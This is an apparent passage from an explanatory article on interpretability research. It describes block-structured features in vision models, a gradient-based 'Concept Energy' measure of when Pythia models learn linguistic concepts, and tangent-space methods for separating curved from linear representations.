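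No list of true shapes exists for a real vision model, so Fel and colleagues asked how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several vectors. For example, choosing 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, while choosing 48 single vectors out of 24,576 takes about 497. But larger blocks need more bits to specify the position inside each block. In the vision model DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions.

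The average stable rank levelled off near 3 even when Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block. Stable rank is the total squared size of a block's outputs divided by the part along their leading direction, so it can be much lower than the number of dimensions in use. In the older vision model InceptionV1, a single block represented curve orientation with several waves, and the first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. If each wave splits its share equally between two dimensions, and all the dimensions are orthogonal, the stable rank is about 3.4, although the first three waves occupy six dimensions.

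Other blocks corresponded to measurable properties of a scene. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional objects lit from different angles and found one DINOv3 block that varied with brightness and another that varied with shadows, whatever the object. In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, moving through a block for pretzels changed the pretzels' shape. But when Jerpelea and Ananthram trained featurizers on DINOv3 and another vision model, CLIP, most features were spread over several blocks. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks are a poor match for language.

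### Loss gradients inside a concept's subspace

A concept's subspace can also help to trace when a language model learns the concept. Wang and colleagues compute the gradient g of the next-token loss with respect to each activation, which gives the direction in which a small change would affect the loss most. If the columns of U span the concept's subspace, the share of squared gradient length inside it is

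π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖² = tr(PG) / tr(G),

where G is the average of ggᵀ. G has the same form as the frame operator, apart from the averaging, with gradients in place of feature vectors.

A random subspace of k dimensions would contain a share k/d on average, where d is the dimension of the activation space. Wang and colleagues compare the measured share, π, with this random share by computing log₂(π ÷ (k/d)). For 16 parts of speech in a model with 1,024 dimensions, the subspace has 15 dimensions and the random share is about 1.5%, so a measured share of 6% would give a value of about 2. They then subtract the value for a control probe trained with one random label per word, because a probe can succeed by memorising words. They call the difference Concept Energy.

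For twelve linguistic concepts at 19 points in the training of two Pythia language models, most values were positive after the first 64 steps. Concept Energy reached its first clear peak before the probe's steepest improvement for eleven concepts in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. However, almost half of the curves had several peaks, and choosing the first favours an early date. The counts were eight and seven for the highest peak, and four in each model for the point at which half the total Concept Energy had accumulated. The order therefore depends heavily on which point on the Concept Energy curve is compared with the probe's improvement.

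The model may not use the concept even if a large share of the gradient lies in the subspace. The subspace comes from a probe, so it may include directions that are only correlated with the labels, and Wang and colleagues did not intervene on it.

### Curved representations

A projector describes a flat subspace, but many representations are curved. A plane that contains a circle also contains every point inside and outside it, so the plane alone does not determine the curve. Other curved representations span many more dimensions than the quantity they represent. For example, the orientation of a curve in an image is a single angle, but the first three waves in InceptionV1's representation of it span six dimensions.

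A flat space can have far fewer dimensions if it only has to fit the activations near one point. For example, a circle of radius 1 stays close to its tangent line near the point where they touch. The circle is only 0.015 from the line after 10° of arc, but 0.5 from it after 60°. Mackey and colleagues therefore estimate a separate tangent space for each activation, containing the directions in which nearby activations vary.

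Their method relies on a difference between linear and curved features. If a linear feature has vector c and strength a, changing a moves the activation along c, so the feature's contribution ac lies in its own tangent space. At a point (cos t, sin t) on a circle around the origin, the tangent direction is (−sin t, cos t), which is orthogonal to the point's vector. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space therefore keeps the linear features and removes the circular ones. Projecting onto the normal space, the orthogonal complement of the tangent space, keeps the circular features and removes the linear ones. For other curves, the separation is only approximate.

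They tested this on a small network trained to add numbers modulo 53 and to reconstruct a list of eight sparse values. The network used two circles, in four dimensions, for the addition and eight other dimensions for the list. After projection onto the tangent space, the network still reconstructed the list but performed no better than chance at addition. After projection onto the normal space, it could still add but reconstructed the list poorly. The case was favourable because the circles were nearly perfect and the network's 16 dimensions were enough for every part to be orthogonal.

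Tracing small changes in the input forward through the network recovered the tangent spaces accurately. Applying principal component analysis to nearby activations gave a noisier result, because some neighbours had different features active.

Mackey and colleagues tested how easily a linear readout could recover expected words from the tangent part, the normal part, and the whole of the activation in three language models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the tangent part did better than the whole activation on five of six task sets and equally well on the sixth. On arithmetic, the normal part did better than the whole activation in OLMo 2 7B, while in Llama 3.2 3B neither part alone did as well as the whole.
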